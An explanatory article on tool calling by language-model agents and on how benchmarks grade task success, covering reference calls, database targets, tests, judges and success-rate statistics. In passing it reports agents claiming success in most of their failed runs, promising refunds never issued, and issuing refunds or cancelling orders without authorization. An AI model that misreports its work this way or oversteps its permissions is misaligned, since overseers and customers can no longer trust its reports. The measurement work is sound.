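# Measuring how well language-model agents use tools: task success rates and the sandboxing of tool calls

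## What happens when a language model uses a tool?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It cannot look up an order in a shop's database, send an email or run a command on its own, but it can write a request in a fixed format that other software can carry out and answer with the result. This exchange is a tool call. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop of tool calls and receives each result before it produces the next step. Developers now connect agents to shells (programs that run typed commands), web services and business applications. They usually measure an agent's skill with tools by the share of test tasks it completes.

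### One refund, call by call

An imaginary online shop uses an agent for customer service. A customer writes that the kettle in her last order arrived cracked and asks for her money back. The agent has to find the order, check the shop's refund policy and issue the refund. The shop's developers have given it four tools: `find_orders`, `read_policy`, `issue_refund` and `cancel_order`.

Tool definitions reach the model as text in its prompt. Each gives the tool's name, a description of what it does and when to use it, and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments the tool accepts. For `issue_refund`, the schema might require an order number, an item number and an amount. According to the developer guide *Function calling*, OpenAI inserts these definitions into the system message (the standing instructions at the head of the prompt) in a syntax on which it has trained the model. The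 definitions therefore count toward the limit on how much text the model can handle, and developers pay for them as input. The guide suggests, as a soft rule, offering fewer than 20 tools at the start of a turn. The model never receives a tool's code, so it can't use the code to fill in what a vague description leaves out.

From the customer's message and the definitions, the model produces a request. Slightly simplified, it looks like this:

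`{"id": "call_1", "name": "find_orders", "input": {"email": "r.okafor@example.com"}}`

The identifier later matches the result to the request (Anthropic, *Handle tool calls*). The model then stops producing text. Nothing has happened in the shop's database yet, because the model "never runs anything on its own" (Anthropic, *How tool use works*).

The harness, the ordinary program around the model that some authors call a scaffold, then picks out the name and the arguments and runs the matching function. The function returns order 5127, which arrived twelve days ago and contains a kettle for 40 dollars and a set of mugs for 18, for a total of 58. The harness labels this result with the same identifier and sends it to the model in a new prompt. Because the model keeps nothing from one prompt to the next, the new prompt also holds the whole conversation so far, including the tool definitions,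 the customer's message and the model's own request.

On the second pass the model requests `read_policy`. The rule that comes back allows a full refund for damaged goods within 30 days, provided that the agent first states the amount and the customer agrees. So the model's next output is a message to the customer and not a tool call. She agrees. The model requests `issue_refund` for order 5127, the kettle's item number and 40 dollars, the tool returns a confirmation, and the model writes a closing message. That makes three tool calls and five passes through the model. In code the core of it is a short loop: as long as the model's output contains a tool call, run the call and send back the result. (For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs this loop on its own servers, and the developer's program receives the finished answer.)

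### Where the refund can go wrong

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) of 1,000 questions that require tools. A language model then assigned one main cause to each of roughly 6,900 failures. The table pairs some of the paper's figures with the form each error could take in the refund.

| Error | In the refund | Share of failures, Bandi and colleagues |
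|---|---|---|
| No tool call | The agent explains how refunds usually work and looks nothing up | 10.5% |
| Wrong tool | It calls `cancel_order` on an order that has already arrived | 9.0% |
| Wrong argument | It requests a refund on order 5172 instead of 5127 | 6.9% |
| No recovery | The tool returns an error and the agent repeats the same call | 10.3% |
| Misread result | It takes 58 dollars, the order total, for the price of the kettle | 7.6% |
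| Missed rule | It issues the refund before the customer has agreed | 1.7% |
| Stopping too early | It reads the refund rule, promises the money and never calls `issue_refund` | 18.7% |

Only about 37% of all failures were in the tool calls themselves. In most of the rest, the agent answered a different question than the one in the prompt or combined correct results in the wrong way. An agent can therefore format every call correctly and still fail, for example by refunding the wrong amount.

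These shares vary widely between models. Early stopping made up 42.8% of the failures of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 3.6% of those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both models from the first half of 2026. OpenAI's older o3 Pro made no tool call in 40% of its failed tasks. The shares also depend on the tasks. MCP-Atlas consists of questions with only a condition or two in the wording and no company policy to follow, so missed rules make up a very small share of the failures in the table.

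Following policy is a large part of customer service. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates retail and airline service desks, each with a database, a set of tools and a written policy. The tools enforce some of the rules. If the agent enters a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error and the agent can correct itself. Other rules exist only in the policy text. For example, an airline passenger's free baggage depends on membership status and cabin class, but the agent has to work out how many bags to charge for and enter that number in the booking tool. If the number is wrong, the tool makes the incorrect booking without returning an error.

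Wrong arguments often result from missing information. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, reports that when a user leaves out a necessary detail, models tend to invent a plausible value instead of asking for it. *FAMA* (2026), a study of agents built on open models, links misread results to long or loosely structured tool outputs, such as verbose logs, in which the right value is present but hard to find. Later calls then use the wrong value. If the model mistakes 58 dollars for the price of the kettle, the refund call that follows is well formed but wrong, and the failure could be classified as either a misread result or a wrong argument. Bandi and colleagues told their diagnosing model to choose the single cause that best explained the failure. That rule is reasonable but leaves a good deal to judgment, so the percentages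 are better treated as rough estimates than as measurements.

### Four things behind one score

The refund involved four things. The model produced text. The harness kept the conversation, ran the calls and ended the loop. The tools were functions with descriptions attached. The environment was everything the calls could read or change, which here was the shop's database and in other tests is a file system or a website. A success rate measures all four together. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes a similar point, that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together.

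Tool design alone can remove a class of errors. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that their program already has. For example, if a customer has picked her order from a menu, the developer can leave the order number out of the refund tool's schema and have ordinary code supply it. The agent then can't mix up 5127 and 5172, and it would probably score higher with the same model. Familiar tool definitions also help. Anthropic publishes definitions for common tools, such as a shell and a text editor, and has trained its Claude models on thousands of successful runs with them. Anthropic says Claude calls these tools more reliably than a custom tool that does the same job. A benchmark with unfamiliar tool definitions may therefore give a lower score for what looks like the same skill.

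The software that carries out the calls can also affect the result in less obvious ways. One example comes from Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, a command that prints more than a set limit, normally 10 megabytes, can lose the beginning of its output while the call still reports success. An agent that needed the first lines will fail without any sign of why. Inspect can return other errors, such as a timeout or a missing permission, to the model, which may then try something else. But if the network connection to the test machine breaks, the run ends in an error that the model never receives. This is called an infrastructure error, because the test equipment failed regardless of what the agent did. *SING* (2026), a study of how agents find the tools they need, likewise separates timeouts and unavailable servers from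 errors in tool use.

It can be hard to tell which of the four has changed a score. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) describes developers working on a harness who see a benchmark result shift by a few percentage points without knowing why. Comparing two models fairly means holding the other three fixed, and even careful testers manage this only in part. Bandi and colleagues, for example, gave every model the same prompts, tools and limit on calls, but connected each one through its provider's own tool-calling interface, so the harness differed slightly across providers.

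### From prompts to a common protocol

In 2022 Shunyu Yao, later the first author of τ-bench, and colleagues introduced ReAct (short for reasoning and acting), which prompts a model to alternate between writing a thought, taking an action and observing the result. Albayaydh and colleagues consider this still the dominant pattern underneath most agents. In early 2023 Toolformer showed that a model could learn, largely without human examples, when to call a calculator or a search engine. In June 2023 OpenAI added function calling to its commercial interface, which separated tool definitions and tool calls from ordinary text. Developers without such an interface did more by hand. Anthropic's *Legacy tool use* describes a method in which the model wrote its calls as tagged text, and the developer had to set the closing tag as a stop signal, run the function and paste the result back between another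 pair of tags.

Each application still needed its own connecting code for each service. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to replace that code with a common standard. A service runs a program, called the server, that lists its tools and accepts calls in a standard format. The application that contains the model is called the host, and it runs a client for the connection, as Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) explains. The shop in the example could put its four tools on one MCP server, and any agent that supports the protocol could use them. The model still receives definitions and produces requests, but the tools may now come from an unknown third party. Since a revision in July 2026, every request has been self-contained, whereas previously the client and server had to open a session first. If a server needs to keep track of something between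 calls, such as a shopping basket, it can return an identifier, which the model passes back as an argument in the next call. Model Context Protocol (2026) reports that this works better than hidden session data because the model can see the identifier, though the model also has to copy it correctly. The protocol is now very widely used. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counts more than 950 servers in Claude's own directory, and benchmarks such as MCP-Atlas run on real MCP servers.

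### Which tasks need a tool?

A task tests tool use only if the model cannot complete it using just its training and the text of the task. The refund qualifies because the order is in a private database and because no money moves until something calls the payment system. Anthropic similarly advises developers that actions with side effects and fresh or private data call for a tool, while translation, summaries and general knowledge do not.

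Many questions can be answered either with a tool or from the model's memory. If a task asks for the date of a famous battle and the grader checks only the answer, a model that remembers the date will pass without using a tool, so the test measures memory instead of tool use. Bandi and colleagues required their task writers to ask for things that depend on outside data, and used worked solutions to check that the tools were necessary. A fact too recent for one model's training data may well be in its successor's, so a task about public facts can stop testing tool use over time. Tasks that rely on private records or require changes to the environment should remain tests of tool use for longer.

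Measuring tool use requires deciding what counts as success. In the refund example, the agent's last message tells the customer that her 40 dollars are on the way, but an agent that never called `issue_refund` can write the same sentence. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that announces a flight booking, which counts as a success only if the reservation exists in the database. The same agent can also succeed on one run and fail on the next, so a single run is weak evidence of the agent's success rate.

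The other problem is where to run the calls. If `issue_refund` reaches the shop's real payment system, every successful run pays out 40 dollars, and the second run starts from an order that has already been refunded. Bandi and colleagues needed 20,000 runs to compare their 20 models. An agent with a shell could do much more damage. Testers therefore run the calls in a sandbox, an isolated environment that they can reset after each run. How they build the sandbox also affects how many runs succeed.

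## How does a benchmark decide whether the task was done?

A benchmark's grader decides whether a run succeeded. The grader can be code, a language model or a person, and it can examine the agent's calls, the records the agent left behind or the text of its last message. As the refund example showed, an agent can promise money in its last message without ever sending it. Readers need to know which of these the grader examined to interpret a success rate.

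### Comparing the call with a reference call

The simplest kind of grader checks a model's tool call without running the tool. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives a model a request and some function definitions, then compares the call it writes with a reference call. A program first turns each call into a syntax tree, with the function's name at the top and the arguments below it, so differences in spacing don't matter but a wrong name or value counts as an error. Because the functions need only descriptions, not working code, the method extends to thousands of them. It also takes few resources to run and gives the same result every time. *Notation Matters* (2026), a study of text formats for tool definitions, rates BFCL the most reproducible of its four benchmarks for that reason. Under the rules in *UniACE* (2026), an evaluation framework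 that includes BFCL, when a request needs several calls at once, they can be in any order, but their names and number must match the reference.

Gorilla, the Berkeley project behind the leaderboard, announced version 4 in July 2025, and researchers were still using it in October 2026. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4* lists 5,106 test cases. About 3,600 are single requests, and in more than 1,100 of those, none of the available functions fits. For example, if a user wants the area of a triangle and the only function computes body mass index, the correct output is no call. The remaining, longer cases are 800 multi-turn conversations, 465 memory tasks and 200 web searches. For the conversations, BFCL runs the calls on simulated systems and also checks the resulting state. According to *Agent-Reflex* (2026), a paper on training agents, a model can be near the maximum score on single calls and still fail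 the conversations.

For the refund, the reference might be a single `issue_refund` call with order 5127, the kettle and 40 dollars as its arguments. The grader would detect a wrong order number, such as 5172, or a wrong amount, such as 58 dollars, but not a refund issued before the customer agreed, since the call is the same either way.

Grading against a reference sequence of calls can fail an agent that did the task well, because most tasks have more than one good sequence. *Forethought* (2026) describes a BFCL case in which a user asks for a flight from Los Angeles to New York. The reference solution uses the airport codes LAX and JFK directly, so an agent that first looked up the codes and logged in to the booking system failed. *Forethought* is not a neutral source, because the system it presents scores higher when such cases count as passes, but the example is convincing. Anthropic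 found that checking for a fixed order of calls makes tests too brittle, and recommends grading what the agent produced rather than the steps it took.

### Comparing the final database with a target state

Yao and colleagues designed τ-bench so that the steps an agent takes would not affect whether it passes. The benchmark has 115 tasks at a retail service desk, which has 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and 50 tasks at an airline desk. A second language model plays the customer, working from a private instruction and revealing details as the conversation goes on. It ends the conversation with a stop marker and never receives the agent's tool calls.

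In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows a return or an exchange on a delivered order, but not both. She prefers whichever saves her more money and wants to hear both amounts. At the end, the grader checks that the database is identical to a target, which differs from the starting database only by the return of the bottle. It also checks that the agent's messages contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64". Each check yields 0 or 1 and the score is their product, so failing either one fails the run. The agent can look up anything along the way, because lookups don't change the database.

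This check works only if each task has exactly one correct end state. If an instruction leaves out the payment method, for example, the simulated customer may choose a different one each time, and a good agent can fail. To find such ambiguities, Yao and colleagues ran every retail task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 Turbo agent and inspected the tasks it rarely or never completed.

For the refund, the target would be a copy of the shop's database with one addition, a 40-dollar refund for the kettle. Comparing the whole database with this target reveals a missing refund or a wrong amount. It also reveals any extra change to the records, even one the task's author never thought to forbid, which is its main advantage over the other methods.

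Checking the records misses any fault that leaves no trace in them. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can issue a return without the customer's confirmation, which breaks the policy, and still pass. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) estimated how often successful runs contain such faults. They ran three models from 2025 on τ-bench and had one of them, GPT-5, check the runs for six kinds of fault, such as breaking a rule, misstating the policy or leaving a customer's question unanswered. Depending on the model and the service desk, between 27% and 78% of the successful runs contained at least one. On retail tasks, no longer counting those runs as successes cut Mistral-Large-3's success rate from 68% to 16% and Kimi-K2-Thinking's from 61% to 27%, which reversed their order. They read all 131 affected airline runs themselves and confirmed 94% to 95% of GPT-5's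 verdicts. The standard is strict, since one misquoted rule disqualifies a run just as an unauthorized refund does. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, and it came out best.

A strict target can also reject a run that arguably deserved to pass. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, after it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. A different problem arises when the correct response is to refuse, because the target is then the unchanged starting database, and an agent that does nothing matches it. Requiring certain words in the reply helps, but searching for fixed strings is crude, since a search for "54.04" rejects a reply that says "about 54 dollars".

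### Running tests afterwards

A benchmark can compare a small, orderly database of orders record by record, but it can't do the same with a computer on which an agent has installed software, because two equally good runs will leave different files. Terminal-Bench, in which the agent types shell commands, therefore tests whether the result works. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) explains that each task has four parts: an instruction, a container (an isolated group of processes with its own files), a set of tests and a reference solution. The reference solution shows that the task can be solved and that the tests accept a working answer.

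*Occamy-1.0* (2026), the report on a model of that name, describes how Terminal-Bench 2.1 is scored. The agent issues commands until it considers the task complete. The testing software then runs test scripts, which the agent has not seen, inside the same container. A task counts as solved only if every test passes, and the score is the share of the 89 tasks solved. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, reports that share for each pairing of model and harness. The tests also need upkeep. Terminal-Bench 4.1 has the same 66 tasks as version 4.0 but updated tests, according to the catalogue on Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* page.

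For the refund, a developer could write a test that searches the payment records for a 40-dollar refund on the kettle. The agent would pass however it issued the refund. But a test covers only what its author thought of. If the agent also cancelled another of the customer's orders, it would still pass this test but fail the database comparison. Tests can also require things that the instruction leaves out. Anthropic mentions Terminal-Bench tasks that called for a script without specifying where to save it, although the tests checked only one location.

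### Checking the claims in the answer

When a task is a question, the environment may have no end state worth checking. This is the case in MCP-Atlas, for which Bandi and colleagues used 36 MCP servers with 220 tools. For each task, the agent gets 10 to 25 of those tools, including 3 to 7 that the reference solution uses and 5 to 10 distractors, typically from the same servers. The prompts avoid naming any tool, and most tasks need three to six calls. About a third contain a condition, so the next call depends on an earlier result.

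In Bandi and colleagues' benchmark, the writer of each task lists the facts that a correct answer must contain. A judge model marks each fact as fulfilled (1 point), partially fulfilled (0.5) or not fulfilled (0), and the run passes if the average exceeds 0.75. Bandi and colleagues also tried thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. They keep a reference sequence of calls for each task but use it only to diagnose failures. In the January 2026 version of the paper, the judge was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It agreed with the majority of three human raters 78% of the time on a sample of 100 tasks, which is not especially high for facts that are supposed to be easy to verify.

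Suppose the refund task were graded on five claims: the order is number 5127, it arrived twelve days ago, the policy allows refunds within 30 days, the kettle cost 40 dollars, and the shop has refunded the money. An answer that gets only the last claim wrong scores 0.8 and passes. If the agent gets the other four right and writes that it issued the refund, it scores 1 even if it never called `issue_refund`. This isn't really a fault in MCP-Atlas, since when the task is to answer a question, the answer is the outcome to check, but the method transfers badly to tasks that require an action.

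The answer key can be wrong too, or go out of date. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) has 750 tasks on 121 live MCP servers. Its annotators judged 99% of the questions valid but only 79% of the reference answers fully correct. The benchmark therefore grades each run by checking its record for required effects rather than by the answer. An effect can be a call to any of several interchangeable tools, or a certain value in a tool's result. A task can also list "minefields", such as deleting the wrong file, and a run that hits one fails.

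This method allows more variation than requiring a fixed sequence of calls, but a really new approach still fails. The benchmark replays recorded tool results to give every model the same data, so a call with no recorded counterpart returns an error. The grader's mistakes are also mostly attempts it should have passed but failed. Human reviewers agreed with about 95% of its passes but only 74% of its verdicts overall.

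### Asking another model

A judge model given the whole transcript, the shop's policy and a list of criteria can also assess things that no database field records. Anthropic sketches a grader for a customer-service refund in which the judge considers whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and based its reply on the policy it had looked up. Ordinary code checks that the refund went through, the support ticket is resolved, the agent verified the customer's identity, and the conversation took no more than ten turns.

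A judge's verdicts can vary. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, evaluated the same model 23 times on LiveMCPBench, which relies on a judge, and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. Judges can also credit an agent with work it only claimed to have done. Anthropic advises developers to grade each criterion separately, to let the judge answer "Unknown", and to compare its verdicts with those of human experts. Experts would take too long to do all the grading. Vaghasiya and colleagues had three experts review 496 runs, which took 89 hours, or about eleven minutes per run.

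A sensible compromise is to let the judge decide as little as possible. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a task in which a hotel guest asks for a quiet room. Code computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, of the final booking database and compares it with the hash of the expected one. The judge answers only one yes-or-no question, whether the agent told the guest that the request is subject to availability, because an agent can phrase this in many good ways. Tool-Veritas, a benchmark that Vaghasiya and colleagues built after their audit, divides the work similarly and does not let the judge overrule a failed check of the records.

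### Four refunds, five graders

The table shows the verdicts of the five methods on four runs of the refund. All four runs end with a message telling the customer that she is getting her 40 dollars back. The first column of verdicts is based on a fixed sequence of reference calls, and the third is based on a test that checks only for the refund.

| Run | Reference calls | Final database | Test for the refund | Claims in the answer | Judge with transcript and policy |
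|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the policy first and looks up the order twice | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| It refunds the kettle and also cancels another order | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Probably fail |
| It promises the refund and never issues it | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Probably fail |
| It issues the refund before the customer agrees | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Probably fail |

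The first run should pass and the other three should fail. Only the judge might get all four right, and the "probably" in its column is a significant caveat. The database comparison gets only the last run wrong, and the shop's developers could fix that without a judge. If `issue_refund` required the agent's program to record the customer's consent first, the database would show when consent was missing. Much of the skill in writing these tasks is making sure that the things that matter are recorded.

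### AutomationBench: 47 applications and no partial credit

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) always requires the agent to record any judgment a task calls for, such as how urgent a request is, in a field that the grader checks. The benchmark comes from Zapier, a company that connects business software, and simulates 47 applications, including Gmail, Slack, Google Sheets and Zoom. Its tasks cover sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources. Language models helped write the tasks, which follow patterns in workflows that Zapier's customers wanted to automate but found difficult to set up. The public set has 600 tasks, and the leaderboard uses another 657 that Zapier keeps private.

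Together, these applications have about 500 endpoints, the addresses at which a program accepts requests. The agent doesn't receive a list of them and has to find the ones it needs. One of its two tools runs a keyword search over descriptions of the endpoints and returns the five best matches, and the other sends a request to an endpoint. The simulated applications keep the format of the real ones, including required fields, results split over several pages and common error messages, but don't reproduce every behavior. The agent gets one instruction, cannot ask questions and has at most 50 steps.

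Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes a sales task in which the agent must mark the Meridian Corp platform deal as won and notify the right team under the company's routing policy. The sales database contains three deals with nearly the same name. One spreadsheet gives the euro's exchange rate as 1.10 in one row and 1.30 in a later one, and another lists the customer first as Mid-Market and then as Enterprise. The later rows are the valid ones, so the deal is worth €120,000 × 1.30 = $156,000 and the customer is an Enterprise account. Under the routing policy, which is in an email, news of Enterprise deals goes to the executive team, and also to the support-escalation team if the account has a serious open case. This account has such a case, but it is filed under the parent company.

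When the agent stops, code checks six assertions about the final state:

- The Meridian Corp deal, and not one of its near-namesakes, has the status "Closed Won".
- The executive team has received an email with the deal's name, the amount of 156,000 dollars and the Enterprise label.
- The support-escalation team has received the same details.
- Three other teams, each of which a plausible mistake would have notified, have received nothing.

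All six must hold, or the run scores zero. The last item stands for three negative assertions, without which an agent could pass by emailing everyone in the company. The assertions are exact and involve no judge. In another task, a Slack message has to contain the text "Due: 2026-02-18", so a message that gives the date as February 18 would fail. Shepard and Salimans list paraphrasing required wording as one of the models' common errors. The assertions also don't check the agent's final reply. The agent had declared success in 72% of the failures of Anthropic's Opus 4.7, 84% of those of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 91% of those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a grader that relied on the final message could have passed a large share of these failed runs.

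When the benchmark launched in April 2026, the best model completed 9.9% of the tasks, so many of them might have been impossible. To check, Shepard and Salimans wrote a hint sheet for each task that named the endpoints and gave clues about the arguments, but not their values. With the hints, even small models such as Anthropic's Haiku scored about 80% to 100%. So the tasks can be done, and the hard part seems to be working out which records and endpoints matter.

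The negative assertions are a weaker safeguard than τ-bench's check, because they cover only the mistakes that someone anticipated. An agent that also deleted an unrelated contact would pass the six assertions above. Comparing all the records would catch the deletion, but it would also reject nearly every correct run, since two agents rarely word an email identically.

### Strict and partial scores for the same agent

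The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs the same 657 private tasks but scores them differently. Its *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) divides the nearly 12,000 assertions into objectives, which the agent has to make true, and guardrails, which are true at the start and must stay true. In the Meridian task, the objectives are the status change and the two emails, and the guardrails are that the three prohibited emails do not go out. The headline score is the share of objectives completed without guardrail violations.

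Strict and partial scoring give very different numbers for the same model. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 9.6% on Zapier's strict measure in April 2026. In July it scored about 38% on the partial measure, an estimate based on a statement that it was some 10 points ahead of GLM-5.2, which scored 27.8%. Zapier may have corrected some tasks in between, but probably not enough to explain a fourfold difference.

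Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon leads on the partial measure with 79.3%. On the strict measure, it has the best result, or ties for it, in four of the six business areas: 59% in sales, 65% in finance, and 68% in both marketing and operations. It is not among the top two models in support or HR, where the second-place scores are 45% and 39%, so its overall strict score can be no higher than about 57%.

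Most of the gap arises because an agent must complete every objective to finish a task. Neon completes about 94% of all objectives. If a task has ten objectives and the agent completes each with a probability of 0.94, independently of the others, it completes all ten with a probability of 0.94¹⁰, or about 54%. Under the same assumptions, an agent that completes 73% of objectives would finish only about 4% of such tasks.

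Real failures are not independent, so neither the partial score nor the strict score can be calculated from the other. Two agents could each have a partial score of 90% on a set of ten-objective tasks. If one agent misses a single objective in every task, its strict score is 0%. If the other completes nine out of ten tasks perfectly and achieves nothing in the tenth, its strict score is 90%.

Guardrails account for the rest of the difference. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 73% of objectives in July but scored 48.6%. (On about 18% of the tasks it fell back to an older model, Opus 4.8.) If a single violation removes all credit for a task, as the definition of the score suggests, then about a third of the objectives it completed were in tasks where it also broke a rule. However, an agent can avoid violations by doing little. Gemma 3 27B Instruct has the fewest per task, 0.00, most likely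 because it changes very little. Zapier's own diagnostic figure, the fraction of all assertions that hold at the end, also gives credit for inactivity because it doesn't separate objectives from guardrails. In the Meridian task, three of the six assertions hold before the agent has done anything, so an agent that stops immediately would get 50%.

The choice of score can affect which work looks difficult. In July, Artificial Analysis found finance the hardest area, with about a third of objectives completed across all models, compared with roughly 60% in support and operations. On Zapier's strict leaderboard in December, the best result was 65% in finance and 46% in support. The models are different, so the newer ones may have improved most at finance. Or support tasks may offer more chances for a small mistake, which strict scoring penalizes heavily.

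Shepard and Salimans defend strict scoring by arguing that businesses do not want half-finished workflows. Anthropic recommends partial credit, because a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails at the first step. Partial scores are more useful to a developer improving a weak agent, since a strict score near zero barely moves until the agent gets entire tasks right. A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs the strict score. If the agent completes 94% of the objectives and reports success every time, someone still has to check all of its work to find the other 6%.

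## What does a success rate say, and how certain is it?

To calculate a success rate, the tester divides the number of runs graded successful on each task by the number of runs of that task, then averages the results over all tasks. An agent that always completes the same three-quarters of its tasks and never completes the rest has a rate of 75%, and so does an agent that completes every task three times out of four. A shop could have its staff handle the requests that the first agent always fails, but it couldn't know in advance which customers the second would fail.

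### At least one success, or nothing but successes

Two further measures distinguish these agents. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. When k is 1, both equal the ordinary success rate. pass@k became common after OpenAI researchers used it in 2021 to test models that write code. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench because a service desk must repeatedly handle the same kind of request correctly.

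To estimate either one, a tester runs the agent n times at a task and counts c successes. C(n, k) stands for the number of different ways to pick k runs out of n. For that task:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The fraction in the pass@k formula is the share of possible picks of k runs that contain only failures. The fraction for pass^k is the share that contain only successes. Suppose the agent attempts the refund eight times and succeeds six times, and k is 4. There are 70 ways to pick four runs out of eight. Only two runs failed, so every pick contains at least one success and the estimate of pass@4 is 1. Fifteen picks contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21. The tester then averages each estimate over the tasks.

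Raising the observed rate to the fourth power, which gives 0.75⁴, or 0.32, overestimates pass^4 on average. For an agent whose true rate is 75%, pass^4 is 0.32, but eight runs will sometimes show seven or eight successes and sometimes four or five, and the fourth power raises the estimate more after lucky runs than it lowers it after unlucky ones. Over many sets of eight runs, this method would average 0.39, while the formula above would average 0.32. A single estimate can still be well off. The estimate of 1 for pass@4 is an example, because four failures in a row are rare but possible (one time in 256, if the true rate is 75%).

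Two agents with the same 50% success rate can have different pass^4 and pass@4 scores. If one always completes the same half of the tasks and never the other half, its pass^4 and pass@4 are both 50%. If the other has a 50% chance of success on each attempt at every task, its pass^4 is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, and its pass@4 is about 94%.

Real agents fall in between. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found that the coding model DeepSWE-preview had a success rate of 34.4% in one of its two harnesses. With five runs per task, its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%. If every task had been equally hard for the model, those figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%. So there were some tasks it could nearly always do, many it could never do, and a wide range in between where success depended on chance.

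The right measure depends on what happens to a failed run. pass@k suits work where a quick and reliable check can identify a good attempt, such as writing a program that comes with a full set of tests. Without such a check, the user has five answers and no way to choose among them. pass@k is also a poor fit for the refund task, because a second attempt could pay the customer twice. For unattended, repeated work, pass^k is less misleading. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each request handles eight in a row correctly only 43% of the time. The plain success rate is enough when someone reviews every result and mainly wants to know how much will need redoing.

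### Ten rounds of the same benchmark

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much a score varies when the agent stays the same. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in an open-source software project and automated tests check the fix. They combined three open models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, which made twelve configurations. (Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, a word or piece of a word. At 0, the model should always choose the most likely token.) They ran each configuration ten times on every task, for a total of 60,000 runs and 1.88 million tool calls.

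The lowest and highest rounds of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Some of the results:

| Model and harness | Temperature | Average of ten rounds | Standard deviation | Lowest and highest round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% | 1.1 | 61.8% to 65.0% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0 | 63.8% | 1.6 | 60.6% to 66.6% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 1.0 | 28.8% to 32.4% |
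| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 1.4 | 21.4% to 26.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 1.8 | 19.8% to 25.2% |

The range somewhat exaggerates the variation because it grows with the number of rounds. The standard deviation, which had a median of 1.5 points, is more useful. At that standard deviation, two single rounds of the same agent will differ by 2 points or more about one time in three. Many papers report improvements of 2 or 3 points from one round of each agent.

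Temperature 0 didn't help. Computers round the results of their arithmetic, and the rounding can depend on the hardware and on how a server groups the requests it is processing, so when two tokens are nearly tied, either can be chosen. In one task, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to the Paginator class of Django, a web framework. Two runs at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens, then one planned to search for the class and the other to check the source code. The run whose first tool call searched a single file ended with a patch in the wrong place, which broke the file, while the run that first searched the whole directory ended with a correct repair. For DeepSWE-preview, temperature 0 lowered the average in nano-agent from 31.4% to 20.4%.

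An agent's average score can also stay steady while the tasks it solves change from run to run. *SWE-agent* (2024), the paper on an early coding harness, reports six runs with GPT-4 on a smaller version of the benchmark. The scores were all between 17.3% and 18.7%, but pass@6 was 32.7%. If the same tasks had succeeded each time, pass@6 would have been about 18%.

How many rounds would settle a comparison? Bjarnason and colleagues use a standard formula. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ points at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs about

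n = 2 × (2.8 × σ / Δ)²

rounds, where σ is the standard deviation between rounds. If σ is 1.5 points, a 5-point difference takes 2 rounds per agent, a 2-point difference takes 9 and a 1-point difference takes 36. Halving the difference quadruples the work.

The standard deviations may not carry over to other agents, because all three models were well behind the leading ones of late 2026 and both harnesses kept the entire conversation in the prompt, whereas many commercial harnesses summarize older parts. Still, there is little reason to expect noise between runs to disappear, since small differences can grow larger over longer tasks. This noise is separate from the systematic shifts caused by changes in test conditions. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* found that tighter hardware limits moved scores by up to 6 points.

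### The tasks are a sample too

The formula for n treats the 500 tasks as fixed, so it applies only to whether one agent is better than another at exactly these tasks. Readers usually want to know how the agents would do at similar work. For that, the choice of tasks also matters, because a different set would have given a different score.

Statisticians measure this kind of uncertainty as a variance, the square of the standard error. Let each task have its own true success probability p, and let a benchmark have N tasks with n runs at each. The variance of the success rate is then

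(variance of p between tasks) / N + (average of p × (1 − p)) / (N × n)

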